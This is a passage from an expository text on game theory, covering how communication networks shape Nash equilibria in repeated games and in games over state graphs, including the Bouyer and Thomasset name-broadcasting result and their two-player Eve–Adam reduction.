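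Players who can send messages may also want to hide a deviation they have suffered. Nava describes a model by S. Nageeb Ali and David Miller in which pairs meet at times that nobody else observes, and players can tell later partners about past defections. If the community shuns defectors forever, a player who has met many defectors has few relationships left to protect, so they gain by hiding what they know and cheating a partner who still trusts them. Permanent shunning therefore supports no more cooperation than each pair could achieve alone. Temporary shunning can support more, because it leaves players with future relationships worth protecting.

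### Games that move between states

In all these models the players face the same choice in every round. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) instead studies games in which the players' joint actions move the play from one state to another. Everyone sees the current state, and payoffs depend on the infinite sequence of states. A one-way link from player a to player b means that b sees a's actions and receives a's messages. Players may attach messages of any length to their actions, because spelling out names through actions could take too long: the play might meanwhile enter a part of the state graph it can never leave.

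In their example, players 2, 3 and 4 earn 1 each as long as the play follows an agreed cycle. Any one of them can divert the play alone, and would earn 2 by doing so repeatedly. Players 0 and 1 always earn 0, but together they can steer the play into one of three final states. Each final state gives 0 to one of players 2, 3 and 4 and 2 to the other two, so punishing the wrong player gives the deviator 2.

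The agreed cycle is an equilibrium outcome if player 4 sees player 3, player 0 sees player 4 and player 1 sees player 0. A report that player 3 or 4 deviated then reaches player 1 within a few rounds, and if no report comes, players 0 and 1 conclude that player 2 deviated. If player 0 sees player 4 but nobody can tell players 0 and 1 about player 3, the cycle is not an equilibrium outcome, because they cannot distinguish a deviation by player 2 from one by player 3.

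Bouyer and Thomasset prove that, whatever the network, a very simple use of messages is enough:

1. While the states follow the agreed sequence, nobody sends anything.
2. When the play first leaves that sequence, everyone who saw the deviator act broadcasts its name.
3. Anyone who receives a name broadcasts it in the next round.

Every equilibrium payoff that players could reach with more elaborate messages is also possible with these rules. Payoffs depend only on the states, so players can ignore a deviation until it changes the state. After that, they need only the deviator's name, and no method spreads it faster than these rules do. The network need not be 2-connected, or even connected, for this result, although the set of equilibrium payoffs in a disconnected network usually depends on who can hear from whom.

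### Turning the search into a two-player game

To find the equilibria, Bouyer and Thomasset construct a game between two imaginary players, Eve and Adam. Eve proposes an action for every original player. Adam either accepts the resulting state or picks another state that one player could have caused by deviating. The new game records every player who could be the deviator. For each of them, it records which players would have heard the deviator's name by now and whom everyone else would suspect.

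Suppose that Adam diverts the play in the five-player example with the chain of observers. The deviator could be player 2, 3 or 4. If player 2 deviated, player 4 knows this because it saw that player 3 did not deviate and knows that it did not deviate itself. Player 0 can rule out only player 4, and player 1 can rule out none of the three. Eve may propose a different plan for each possible deviator, but she must give a player the same action in any two cases that the player cannot tell apart. Player 0 must therefore take the same action in the next round whether player 2 or player 3 deviated.

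Eve wins for a given list of payoffs if the play yields those payoffs when Adam always accepts, and if no possible deviator gets more than its listed payoff when Adam does not always accept. She has a winning strategy exactly when the original game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs, and her strategy can be converted into such an equilibrium.

The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, because Adam's positions include all of Eve's possible proposals. The number of Eve's positions, however, is at most

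|V| + |V| · |T|² · (d + 2),

where |V| is the number of states, |T| is the size of the table that lists the next state for every combination of actions, and d is the longest finite distance between two players in the communication graph. If every action is always available and the number of players grows only logarithmically with the size of the original game's description, the whole new game has polynomial size. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since the table itself grows exponentially with the number of players: 20 players with two actions each already need more than a million entries per state. When each player simply wins or loses according to which states recur for ever (a parity condition), an algorithm can then decide in polynomial space whether a suitable equilibrium exists.

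### Some equilibrium or a good one

A repeated game with finitely many actions always has an equilibrium, because the players can play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round, whatever they see. The three firms, for example, can each make 3 in every round on any network, even one with no links. The conditions on networks concern what else players can achieve in equilibrium.

Better observation sometimes doesn't change equilibrium payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Renault and Tomala show that if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the average equilibrium payoffs are those of mutual defection under every form of observation. The three firms' one-shot equilibrium gives each of them 9, well above the minmax level of 0, so even near the end a firm that deviates can be punished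 with a payoff below 9. With full observation, the firms can average close to 12 each if the fixed number of rounds is large enough.

Games that move between states may have no equilibrium unless players randomise, so Bouyer and Thomasset distinguish between finding any equilibrium and finding one whose payoffs meet given requirements. In their five-player example, the agreed cycle pays players 2, 3 and 4 just 1 each, and it is not an equilibrium on the network where player 3 cannot be exposed. Another equilibrium still exists on that network. If players 2, 3 and 4 change their actions together at the start, play moves to a state that pays them 3 each, the most they can get, and nobody then has a reason to deviate or needs to be watched.
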